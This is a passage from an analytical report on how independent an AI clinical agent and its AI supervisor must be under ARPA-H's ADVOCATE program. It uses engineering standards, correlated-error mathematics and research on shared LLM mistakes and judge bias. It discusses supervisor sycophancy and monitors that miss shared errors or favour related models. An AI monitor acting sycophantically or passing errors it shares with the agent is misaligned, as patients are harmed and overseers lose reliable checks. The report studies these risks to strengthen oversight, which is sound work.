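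Whether the two systems make independent errors can be judged only from their results. For example, if the supervisor caught the agent's own mistakes with antibiotics as often as equally difficult ones planted by evaluators, that would suggest independence. Systems that are fully separate in every other respect may still make the same errors, because some cases mislead almost anyone. A patient who says she takes her tablets, but stopped a month ago, may fool the agent, the supervisor and a cardiologist.

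### What ARPA-H demands

ARPA-H uses "independent" in several ways. Its solicitation calls the supervisor an independent oversight agent and expects it to detect errors independently, but two passages are more specific.

ARPA-H required technical independence in bids for both agents. It defined this as the capacity to work with a different partner "without the need for a change to the agent" (the swap criterion). Elsewhere, ARPA-H says keeping the agents technically independent is meant to let the supervisor evaluate the clinical agent accurately.

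No organisation leads a team for both agents, so the bidding rule hardly applies. ARPA-H nevertheless imposes a similar requirement on every team. Both agents must connect through a common programming interface, and the supervisor must be disease-agnostic. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to qualify as a Medical Device Development Tool, a tool the FDA accepts for evaluating medical devices. It also hopes the supervisor will become the industry's standard monitor, which would be unlikely if the supervisor worked with only one company's product.

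In the other passage, which concerns training, ARPA-H says the supervisor's developers should build and train its model independently of the clinical agent, calling this "essential to prevent overfitting and minimize 'AI sycophancy'". A model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. A supervisor trained only on Updoc's outputs might learn to detect errors by a phrase that tends to accompany them, and then miss those errors when Updoc's wording changes.

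Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with whoever it is dealing with. A sycophantic supervisor would accept the agent's confident argument for the higher dose. Joint training could make this worse. If developers reward the pair for working together smoothly, approving is often the easiest way for the supervisor to earn the reward. Separate training removes that pressure, but the supervisor may still inherit some sycophancy from its foundation model, since developers commonly train such models on human ratings, and people tend to like agreement.

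The solicitation does not require the two agents to use different foundation models. Teams may not build their own, so two of them can choose the same existing model. The February amendments do not appear to have added such a requirement. SamSearch's list of the sections that ARPA-H revised does not include the one on the supervisor's training. In the section with the swap criterion, ARPA-H reworded only the paragraph that bars health systems from bidding for the agents. In his summary of the second amendment, Apadula mentions the separate submissions but no requirement about models.

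ARPA-H also wants a good deal of sharing. The teams must pool data access and resources to produce a single multi-agent product, and each has to sign an agreement to share data, technical knowledge and inventions as far as practicable. Some of this is unavoidable, because a supervisor that cannot read the agent's outputs is useless. The result is a mixture of separation and sharing:

| What could be separate | What ARPA-H asks for | What the two agents may still share |
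|---|---|---|
| Ownership and money | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Commercial partners, such as OpenAI, which works with both Stanford and Updoc |
| Development team | Independent development and training | Technical knowledge that the teams exchange |
| Foundation model | No new model built from scratch | The model itself |
| Training data | Patient records from the same health systems | Habits and mistakes in those records |
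| Information at the time of decision | Checks on patients' inputs and the agent's outputs | Wrong or missing values in the chart |
| Running infrastructure | Connection to the same record systems | Data feeds and outages |
| Errors | No limit on overlap | Any error that follows from the links above |

### Testing the swap criterion

The swap criterion suits some purposes. If every clinical agent works with every supervisor, ARPA-H can drop one clinical agent and the others can continue. A hospital could also replace a weak supervisor and keep its clinical agent, which helps safety because the hospital would otherwise have to keep using the weak supervisor.

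Testing whether each system can work with another partner doesn't reliably show whether the two make different errors. A pair can pass and still share errors, or fail even though the two systems err differently. Suppose one company builds a clinical agent and another builds a supervisor on the same foundation model, and both systems use the common interface. Each can work with another partner, so the pair passes. But if the model underestimates the danger of taking trimethoprim with spironolactone, both systems may miss it in every patient who takes the two drugs.

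Hospital pharmacists might instead write a supervisor as a table of drug interactions, with a custom connection to one company's internal data format. Programmers would have to rewrite this supervisor before it could work with another company's agent, so it fails the criterion. But it catches the prescription that the other pair let through, because the table lists the interaction. Its errors will be quite different from a language model's, because it uses only the information the pharmacists entered and retrieves it exactly as written.

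The coin-tossing supervisor would pass as well, since it works equally badly with any partner.

The criterion fails as a safety test because it covers only whether an agent can be connected, not how well it performs afterwards. ARPA-H could extend the idea by having Stanford develop its supervisor with two of the three clinical agents while evaluators hold back the third. The evaluators would then connect the third agent and compare the share of its serious errors that the supervisor catches with the share it catches for the other two. A sharp drop would suggest overfitting. Some general-purpose models could serve as extra agents in this test, since the common interface would make them fairly easy to connect. The test would miss a blind spot shared by all four systems, because the supervisor would do equally badly on that kind of error with every agent. To find such a blind spot, evaluators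 need cases whose correct answers do not come from a similar model.

### What older engineering standards require

Long before language models existed, engineers had to decide how far to separate a checker from what it checks. Among their standards, IEEE 1012 covers people who test a system during its development and use, while IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 cover equipment that steps in when a system fails. ADVOCATE has both kinds of checker, with the Johns Hopkins laboratory testing the agents and the supervisor intervening.

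IEEE 1012 comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, and IEEE (2025) published the current edition. The standard recognises three kinds of independence for testers:

- Technical independence means that the testers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They should use their own tools, or check any they share with the developers, because a faulty tool can hide the fault it was meant to find.
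- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to test and how, and can report its findings without the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that the developers do not control the testers' budget, so they cannot cut it when the findings become awkward.

The Johns Hopkins laboratory fits the descriptions of managerial and financial independence well because its contract is with ARPA-H, not the teams. The IEEE (2012) edition defines independent verification and validation in an "informative" annex, which in a standard means guidance rather than a requirement.

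"Technical independence" therefore has two meanings. IEEE 1012 uses it for people who approach the problem afresh, while ARPA-H's ADVOCATE solicitation uses it for products that can work with different partners. A supervisor written by the clinical agent's own engineers could meet ARPA-H's definition but not IEEE's. The IEEE definition is closer to what patients need, because people who form their own understanding of a problem may plausibly make different errors. However, it was written for human testers and does not cover two teams that get much of their medical understanding from the same model.

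An earlier edition, by IEEE (2005), suggests that testers check reused software by building their own prototype and comparing the results. It warns that errors in the prototype can mask similar errors in the software, but adds that two independent sources should rarely produce similar errors. That may be a fair hope for two groups of programmers working from a written specification, but two products of one foundation model are not independent in that sense. The edition also suggests comparing software with an earlier system, and warns of "inheritance of errors" if the earlier system had hidden problems. The same risk applies to any supervisor that judges treatment by past clinical decisions, as Stanford's will where trial data are lacking.

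The other two standards come from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general and is the parent of IEC 61511, which IEC (2016) issued for process plants such as refineries. In a chemical reactor, for example, a control system continuously adjusts the heating to keep the temperature steady. A separate safety system acts only if the temperature passes a limit, and then cuts off the fuel. Designers must either keep the control system separate and independent enough that its failures cannot disable the safety system, or build the control system to the stricter safety standard.

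The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide from an industry group, gives five reasons for separating control and safety systems. Separation reduces faults common to both, and it leaves engineers free to change the control system, which changes far more often than the safety system. It also makes the safety system easier to validate and to secure against intrusion. Finally, engineers have less to analyze because there are fewer ways one system might disturb the other.

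Most of these reasons apply to clinical agents. Atman or Tempus may want to update an agent every few weeks, and a hospital would not want each update to alter the supervisor. ARPA-H, however, asks for continuous learning in both the agent and the supervisor. A plant engineer would be uneasy about a safety system that keeps changing, because the tests it passed last year may be poor evidence of how it behaves now.

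The Association describes four degrees of separation. Air-gapped systems share nothing and often come from different suppliers. Interfaced systems add a data link. Integrated systems keep separate controllers but connect them to the same network, sometimes with a shared workstation for the engineers. In a common system, one controller does both jobs. ADVOCATE's pair is closest to the integrated type, since both agents are on the same hospital network. ARPA-H also wants the supervisor to be able to change the clinical agent's settings over a link with a delay of less than a tenth of a second.

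Process engineers also look at the whole chain, from the sensors through the wiring and the controller to the valve. In the clinic, the laboratory test is the sensor and the prescription order is the valve. Stanford can separate its supervisor's reasoning from the agent's, but both will normally rely on the same blood sample. If blood cells burst in the tube, they release potassium and the result is falsely high. Both systems may then refuse a dose increase that the patient needs. An engineer would add a second sensor. The nearest clinical equivalent is a repeat blood test, which is too much trouble for every prescription but reasonable when a surprising value would change the treatment.

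Having different suppliers is weaker evidence of different designs in the AI industry than in process plants, because both suppliers may rent the most complicated part of their system from the same third company. For process plants, the Association says that separate vendors and design teams give some assurance that engineers have dealt with common faults implicitly. A vendor that supplies both systems has to address those faults explicitly, typically by using different hardware or software. It also needs separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate engineers. A hospital that buys its two agents from different suppliers should still ask for the explicit evidence that the Association expects from a single supplier.

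### Hard cases

The clinical agent and its supervisor may come from different companies but use the same foundation model. Having separate owners and engineers, and perhaps separate training data, protects this pair well against commercial pressure and against one team's private assumptions about how long a blood test stays valid. The pair has little protection against gaps in the shared model's medical knowledge. Different instructions and further training will make the two agents behave somewhat differently, but a buyer has no reason to assume that they differ on the cases that matter. The pair could still be acceptable if the supervisor has a strong component that does not depend on the model, such as a maintained list of drug interactions. Stanford's rule-based stage may be valuable for this reason.

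**One company, two foundation models.** The company may rent its models from two developers that use different data and training methods, so one model may contain information about trimethoprim that the other lacks. But the same managers set the release date and the supervisor's threshold. If the supervisor holds up too many prescriptions in the month before a launch, they can loosen the threshold, however good both models' medical knowledge is. An outside body would remove much of this problem if it controlled the threshold and received the supervisor's records directly.

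A buyer should prefer systems built on different models if the main worry is gaps in medical knowledge, and systems from different companies if it is commercial pressure. ADVOCATE ensures that the two systems come from different organisations and leaves the choice of models to the teams.

**A fixed rule layer inside the clinical agent.** Unlike the rule system at Updoc, Atman's rule engine makes the clinical decisions. It contains 9,600 pairings of drugs with the conditions they treat and more than 100 procedures for sorting symptoms by urgency. Before proposing a drug, it checks the patient's record for anything that rules the drug out. For each recommendation, it records the logic, the evidence and a hazard class under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. This makes its decisions easier to inspect, but the engine cannot provide an independent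 check on them.

Updoc's rules, which ARPA-H describes as separating conversation from clinical authority, are closer to a checker. Rules and language models fail in different ways, so the rules are a safeguard against errors such as an invented dose. But they are not independent of the clinical agent as a whole, because Updoc controls both the rules and the conversational model, and the rules may rely on that model for their facts.

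IEC 61511 sets requirements for treating an ordinary control system as a protection layer and caps the credit designers may claim for it at a tenfold reduction in risk. By analogy, a hospital could count a company's internal rules as protection, within a limit, and still require a separate supervisor. The figure of ten does not carry over, because it comes from experience with industrial equipment.

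Atman's agent does not use a language model to make clinical decisions. This may help Stanford's supervisor, because its auditing agent is less likely to repeat the reasoning behind those decisions. Shared errors would be more likely in reading charts and understanding phone calls, where both systems use language models. Evaluators who test Atman's agent with Stanford's supervisor should therefore check most carefully the facts that one or both could misread. Atman also mentions a "shadow agent" that trains and validates its system in clinical settings. As described, this component helps shape the behaviour it later approves, so its approval could not count as independent.

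In 2024, Hippocratic AI, whose agents handle phone calls with patients, presented Polaris, a system in which a primary language model holds the conversation and several specialist models support it with checks on, for example, medicines and laboratory values. If a patient mentions taking twice the usual amount of a painkiller, the medicines model can prompt the primary model to respond. This division of labour can plausibly catch mistakes that a single model would make while also keeping up a friendly conversation.

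Hippocratic AI described training the models together in repeated rounds so that they cooperate well. That is a sensible method for a clinical agent, but it is close to what ARPA-H forbids between an agent and its supervisor. The specialists also belong to the company whose product they check. ADVOCATE's solicitation allows either agent to consist of several agents, so the whole of Polaris would count as the clinical agent and would need an outside supervisor.

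### The case for checking in-house

In-house checking is still valuable because a company's own checkers can see things that an outside supervisor usually cannot, including the training data, the intermediate steps and the list of changes in the latest update. If an agent begins to accept old potassium results, Stanford's supervisor might detect and report the pattern after dozens of cases. An engineer at the company could search the recent changes, find the line of code that dropped the date and fix it the same afternoon. In-house checkers can also stop a faulty version before it reaches any patient. Because they work closely with the developers, they may understand a strange output that an outsider would repeatedly flag as an error.

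A hospital would do best to have the company's checks remove what errors they can and the outside supervisor examine the rest. But the two overlap, because the supervisor would have caught many of the errors the company's checks remove. Suppose an agent without internal checks would make 700 obvious serious errors, such as tenfold overdoses, and 300 subtle ones. If the outside supervisor catches 95 percent of the obvious errors and 60 percent of the subtle ones, it misses 35 obvious and 120 subtle errors, or 155 in total. If the company's checks first remove all 700 obvious errors, the supervisor still misses the 120 subtle ones. The company's checks have then removed 70 percent of the agent's errors but reduced the number that reach patients by only 23 percent.

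The supervisor's catch rate also drops, from 84.5 percent to 60 percent, although the supervisor itself has not changed. A hospital that saw only this figure might replace a supervisor that was working as well as before. The company would protect more patients by using its privileged access to look for subtle errors than by adding another rule against overdoses, which the outside supervisor nearly always catches.

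## What happens when both systems make the same mistakes

Most pairs of agents will have partly correlated errors. Because serious errors are rare, even a small overlap can account for most of the serious errors that reach patients.

### The chance that both are wrong

Let *p* be the probability that the clinical agent errs on a case and *q* the probability that the supervisor does. The supervisor errs if it passes a wrong action or flags a correct one. Each system scores 1 when it errs and 0 when it is right. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both err, so its average is the probability that both err. If the errors are independent, this probability is *pq*. Any excess over *pq* is the covariance of the two scores.

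The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. For scores of 0 and 1, these are √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*q*(1 − *q*)). Rearranging gives

P(both err) = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Every joint error is a missed error, since the agent proposed something wrong and the supervisor passed it. With *p* at 3 percent and *q* at 5 percent, *pq* is 0.0015, which gives the 15 missed errors in 10,000 actions calculated earlier. The square root is about 0.037, so each 0.1 of correlation adds roughly 37 missed errors. At *r* = 0.2, the supervisor misses about 89 errors.

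A correlation of 0.2 is stronger than it sounds, because the highest possible *r* here is about 0.77. The agent makes 300 errors and the supervisor 500, so at most 300 can coincide. If all 300 did, the supervisor would catch none of the agent's errors. A correlation of 0.2 is about a quarter of the way from independence to that point.

### Why the flawed pair looks better

The next table keeps both error rates fixed and changes only the correlation.

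| Correlation *r* | Missed errors | Errors caught | False alarms | Actions passed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 95% | 485 | 92.3% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 52 | 83% | 448 | 93.0% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 89 | 70% | 411 | 93.8% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 164 | 45% | 336 | 95.3% | 95% |
| 0.77 (maximum) | 300 | 0% | 200 | 98.0% | 95% |

The supervisor gives 500 wrong verdicts in every row. Each one that moves from a case the agent got right to a case it got wrong means one fewer false alarm and one more missed error. Staff notice only the false alarms. At *r* = 0.2 they receive about 620 flags instead of 770 and spend 52 hours on them instead of 64. The two systems also agree on 93.8 percent of actions instead of 92.3 percent, which a vendor could present as a sign of reliability. But one in 105 passed actions is now seriously wrong, up from one in 615.

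ARPA-H's accuracy target may not reveal the difference because it doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. The supervisor's verdicts are correct at least 95 percent of the time in every row, even the last, where it never stops a serious error. Counting missed errors requires reviewing actions that both systems considered safe, which a hospital has little reason to do routinely. Estimates of the agent's error rate that rely on the supervisor's verdicts will be too low.

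### Errors the supervisor cannot see

Correlation describes a general tendency to fail together. Sometimes the problem is more specific: a common-cause failure, such as a wrong laboratory value or a gap in a shared foundation model, makes some of the agent's errors invisible to the supervisor. Let *c* be the share of the agent's errors that are invisible in this way and *m* the share of the others that the supervisor misses. The total share missed is

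*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*

If 20 percent of the agent's 300 errors are invisible to the supervisor, it misses all 60 of those and 5 percent of the other 240, for a total of 72. False alarms stay at 485, because the common cause affects only cases where the agent was wrong. The result is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14.

This model suggests a different way to improve the pair, which is to reduce the share of errors the supervisor cannot see. A much better supervisor that missed only 1 percent of the visible errors would still miss 62 errors in total. Halving the invisible share to 10 percent, with the supervisor's ordinary performance unchanged, would reduce the total to about 44. Reliability engineers call this shared fraction the beta factor, and they look for common causes because a better checker cannot catch errors it has no way of seeing.

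Shared causes also tend to concentrate the harm in one group of patients. Sixty errors that the supervisor cannot detect might all affect patients who take the same two drugs. The supervisor would catch 76 percent of errors overall, but none of the dangerous prescriptions for those patients.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to solve a similar problem with N-version programming, in which *N* teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the programs fail independently, several are very unlikely to fail together.

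In the mid-1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and reported the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in Irvine, California, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

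Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, they would have failed together on about 126 tests, a tenth as many.

Programs written at different universities still failed the same tests. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program also failed all of them. Another Virginia program shared 325 failures with that Irvine program, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. The correlation for that second pair was about 0.22, close to the value at which missed errors rose from 15 to 89. However, these were the two worst pairings. In 126 of the 162 pairings between the universities, the programs never failed together, often because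 at least one of them rarely failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line but missed one of the two ways this can happen. The programmers had worked separately but had the same gaps in their understanding of numerical methods and geometry. Neither mistake came from the specification or from copying.

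Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from a single, fairly small application and might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment does establish that separate development cannot by itself guarantee independent failures, so Stanford and ARPA-H have to test for independence.

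Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, had offered an explanation that requires no contact between the teams. Their key idea is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a program, chosen at random from all those that teams might write, fails on input *x*. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

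E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The squared average is what independence predicts. The variance of θ is the excess, and it disappears only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to a clinical agent and a supervisor, except that the covariance of their two difficulty functions replaces the variance. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 cases are hard. The agent errs on 21 percent of the hard cases and 1 percent of the easy ones, for a total of 300 errors. The supervisor errs on 32 percent and 2 percent, for a total of 500. If their errors are independent within each group, both err on about 67 hard cases and 2 easy ones. They therefore share about 69 errors, compared with the 15 expected if their errors were independent across all 10,000 cases.

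Hard cases, such as a patient who has stopped taking her tablets without telling anyone, remain hard even when the teams are separate. The covariance between the two systems' errors falls only if different cases are hard for each, as is probably true of a language model and a drug-interaction table.

Testing can also make two systems more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's approach to programs still being debugged and examines the trade-off between making each version more reliable and keeping the versions diverse. In ADVOCATE, the builders of both agents may correct their systems against the same hospitals' records. Both would then fix the errors those records reveal and miss the others. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of acceptance tests so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.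 The health systems could do something similar by reserving some records for Stanford alone.

### How similar language models' errors are

The ADVOCATE agents will build on existing models, so the overlap between those models' errors matters more than the overlap between student programs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap on two sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other covering 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average in the set of 349 models, compared with 13 percent if wrong choices were random. In the set of 71 models, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent.

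A supervisor that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's will miss a mistake that both make. If the agent prescribes the wrong drug and the supervisor, reasoning separately, arrives at a different wrong drug, the supervisor will flag the prescription. This protects the patient even though neither system found the right treatment. If the supervisor arrives at the same wrong drug, the prescription goes through.

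Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong options look much more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore adjusts its measure for how often other models choose each question's wrong answers. The adjustment helps researchers identify causes, but a patient is in equal danger whether two systems agree on a wrong dose because of their training or because the dose looks plausible.

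Using models from different companies reduced shared mistakes only slightly. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points in the larger set of models and 2.2 points in the smaller. Both differences are small compared with the 30 points by which agreement in the larger set exceeded chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

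Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two good models agree often simply by both being right. For yes-or-no outcomes their measure reduces to

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the example, the agent and supervisor would agree on 92.3 percent of actions by chance alone, and at *r* = 0.2 they agree on 93.8 percent. The measure is then about 0.19, which shows an overlap that is hard to see in the raw percentages.

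The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. The hard inputs that Eckhardt and Lee described may therefore be only part of the explanation for language models, whose developers also use much the same text and training methods. Goel and colleagues did not establish which of these causes the trend. Both studies used models that are now old. If the trend has continued, the best models available to ADVOCATE's teams may share more of their mistakes than those models did.

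Two papers from 2026 report ordinary correlations, but between numerical errors rather than right-or-wrong verdicts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because an event nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

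*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that require a rough estimate of a quantity. Across its four data sets, errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. Using a different model therefore reduced the correlation considerably, but much of it remained. Choosing a model from another family made no detectable further difference.

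None of these studies gives a value of *r* for a clinical agent and its supervisor. They used exam questions, forecasts and estimates, while a supervisor has a patient's record and can look things up. But they do make it unreasonable to assume that *r* is zero just because the agent and the supervisor come from different companies.

### Judges that favour related models

A supervisor may also approve an error because the agent's answer resembles what the supervisor would have written. In a task close to a supervisor's job, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether free-text answers from 39 others were right or wrong, without seeing the correct answer. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Those models might have earned higher scores by being more accurate, so the researchers controlled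 for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

In one example, a large Qwen model acting as judge accepted 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent, so the judge overrated both models by a wide margin and ranked the weaker one higher.

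Preference for related models can also arise through training data. Developers often fine-tune a smaller "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher" model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two student models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. The researchers measured bias by comparing a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate across both judges in the pairing.

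In four of the six pairings, a student's win rate when judged by its own teacher was on average 16 to 28 percent above the average from both judges. For example, a student preferred 62 percent of the time by its own teacher and 38 percent by the other judge would score 24 percent. The two pairings of GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 showed almost no bias, so leakage is not inevitable. Leakage grew with the proportion of model-written data in the training set and was strongest on subjective questions.

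If a clinical agent's builders fine-tune it on answers from one model and Stanford uses the same model as a judge, the supervisor may overrate the agent's reasoning. To find this link, a hospital would also have to ask which model wrote the agent's training examples, because checking which foundation models the two agents run on would not reveal it.

Research since then has produced mixed results. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studies medical answers, reports that every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did. The bias persisted after the researchers accounted for answer order and generous scoring. Removing the scoring criteria did not weaken it, so the judges were not simply rewarding answers that fitted the criteria. Revealing who had written each answer reduced it slightly. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same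 amount, but that calculation included each judge's verdict on its own answer, so it cannot show whether judges favour other models in their family.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), on the other hand, found no detectable preference among judges for answers from the Llama, Qwen or Sarvam families after it removed differences in quality. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong tendency for judges to report fewer failures in models from their own families. As *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out in its review, this research repeatedly has difficulty separating favouritism from quality, because a good model's answers may deserve the high marks it gives them.

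A judge that ranks its own answer first also makes a less serious mistake than one that approves a dangerous answer, because a biased ranking harms nobody if every answer is safe. Goel and colleagues' result is more worrying for ADVOCATE because their judges accepted or rejected each answer on its own, as STEWARD will have to do.

### Mixed models in medicine

Medical experiments suggest that combining different models helps, but less than the best early results implied. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind ClinGuard, used 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. Physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. The researchers first tested 31 models. The models made potentially severe errors in up to 22 percent of cases, and 77 percent of the severe errors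 were omissions, such as not ordering a critical test.

Omissions are a particular problem when both systems make the same errors. If neither system suggests a necessary test, nothing on the screen will prompt anyone to ask about it.

In the original study, one model advised on the case and others revised its advice to reduce harm. Teams of three with more varied models and suppliers were safer than teams of three copies of one model. The best teams of three scored 8 percentage points higher on safety than the best single models. That comparison may overstate the teams' advantage, because the researchers picked the top five from each group and there were many more possible teams than single models.

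A revised version from 2026 used stronger models and a stricter comparison, which matched teams by size and by the model that did the final review. Teams in which a model reviewed another model's work scored 2.6 percentage points higher than teams in which it reviewed its own, on a score that weights errors by their harm. But Wu and colleagues found that the choice of final reviewer made a bigger difference than whether the models were mixed. Some teams did worse than the best model alone, so adding a different model does not always improve results.

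*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) reports results more favorable to variety. Teams of models from several vendors consistently outperformed both single models and single-vendor teams, and they recovered some correct diagnoses that every individual model had missed. The paper attributes most of the benefit of teamwork to the mix of vendors. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) compares councils of four models with individual models on 100 written cases about eye disease. This comparison can show whether a council helps, but it provides little evidence about variety because the study did not include councils made up of a single model.

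All these teams cooperated to write a better answer. A supervisor only decides whether to pass or hold an action that another company's agent has already proposed. The experiments therefore support using different models, but they do not show how many of the agent's serious errors STEWARD would catch.

### A stronger supervisor on the same model

The choice of reviewer mattered so much in NOHARM that a hospital might reasonably ask why it should accept a weaker supervisor just because it runs on a different model. A model can be better at checking answers than at writing them. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that models were typically more accurate when choosing among proposed answers than when producing one. But the checker in that experiment had several answers to choose from, and a supervisor often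 has only one.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models that solve problems better generally verify solutions better too, which favours the strongest supervisor. But a model gained little from checking its own answers, and models from another family were often more useful checkers. The benefit of checking shrank as the solving and checking models' answers became more alike.

The joint-error formula can put a price on similarity. The stronger supervisor on the agent's own model, with error rate *q*₁ and correlation *r*₁, misses fewer errors than a weaker one on a different model, with *q*₂ and *r*₂, if

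*pq*₁ + *r*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)) < *pq*₂ + *r*₂√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

Suppose that the agent errs on 3 percent of cases, the different-model supervisor errs on 5 percent, and the same-model supervisor's errors correlate with the agent's at 0.2. The break-even point depends on how independent the different model really is:

| Correlation with the different model | Errors it misses | Error rate the same-model supervisor needs to match it | False alarms, different model | False alarms, same model at break-even |
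|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.18% | 485 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 34 | 0.84% | 466 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 52 | 1.9% | 448 | 137 |
| 0.15 | 71 | 3.3% | 429 | 258 |

To match a different model whose errors were independent of the agent's, the same-model supervisor would have to be about 28 times as accurate, which is hardly realistic. If the different model's errors also correlate with the agent's at 0.15, the same-model supervisor only needs to cut its error rate from 5 to 3.3 percent. A stronger model could plausibly do that, and it would raise far fewer false alarms. Evidence that models from different companies share many errors therefore strengthens the objection, because a hospital that switches models may gain less independence than it expects.

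An independent supervisor that errs on almost 30 percent of cases would miss about as many of the agent's errors as a same-model supervisor that errs on 5 percent, if the same-model supervisor's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the agent's. But the independent supervisor would also raise nearly 2,900 false alarms in 10,000 actions, which would take about 240 hours to review at five minutes each. A hospital that couldn't staff those reviews would be better off with the same-model supervisor, despite its shared errors.

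These figures assume that the correlation stays at 0.2 as the supervisor improves, which it may not. If the stronger supervisor improves mainly on cases that the agent already gets right, the number of missed errors will barely fall. The common-cause model describes the extreme case, in which 60 of the agent's 300 errors are invisible to any supervisor that uses the same AI model. Even if such a supervisor caught every other error, it would miss those 60. A supervisor that used a different model and caught just over 80 percent of all the errors would miss fewer, provided that it had no large blind spot of its own.

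So the objection is sound when the stronger supervisor is much stronger and the alternative is not very independent, but it fails when the shared model has a serious gap in its knowledge. Nobody can tell from a general benchmark whether it has one. Stanford could reduce the conflict by combining the strongest model it can get with a drug-interaction table. If the table caught 20 of the 60 invisible errors, the total missed would fall from 72 to 52. Halving the supervisor's miss rate on visible errors would lower it by only six.

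Evaluators can measure whether the two systems err independently, at least when error rates are as high as these. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software. A clinical agent that errs on 3 percent of its actions produces far more failures to study. Reviewers would find about 100 serious errors among 3,300 actions. A supervisor with independent errors should miss about 5 of them, compared with 30 at a correlation of 0.2, a difference that would be obvious even after allowing for chance. At five minutes an action, the review would take about 275 hours, and the reviewers would have to work without seeing either system's verdict.

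## Judging the clinical agent from the supervisor's verdicts

A supervisor can also be used to measure how often the clinical agent is wrong once patients depend on it. Before deployment, evaluators can compare the agent with cardiologists on test cases. After deployment, a hospital whose agent takes 10,000 actions a week has reference judgements only for the few hundred that clinicians review, while the supervisor gives a verdict on all of them. ARPA-H plans to use those verdicts. In its solicitation, it asks health systems how they will "evaluate CVD agent effectiveness via the Supervisory Agent", and it wants the supervisor to send aggregated, de-identified data to regulators.

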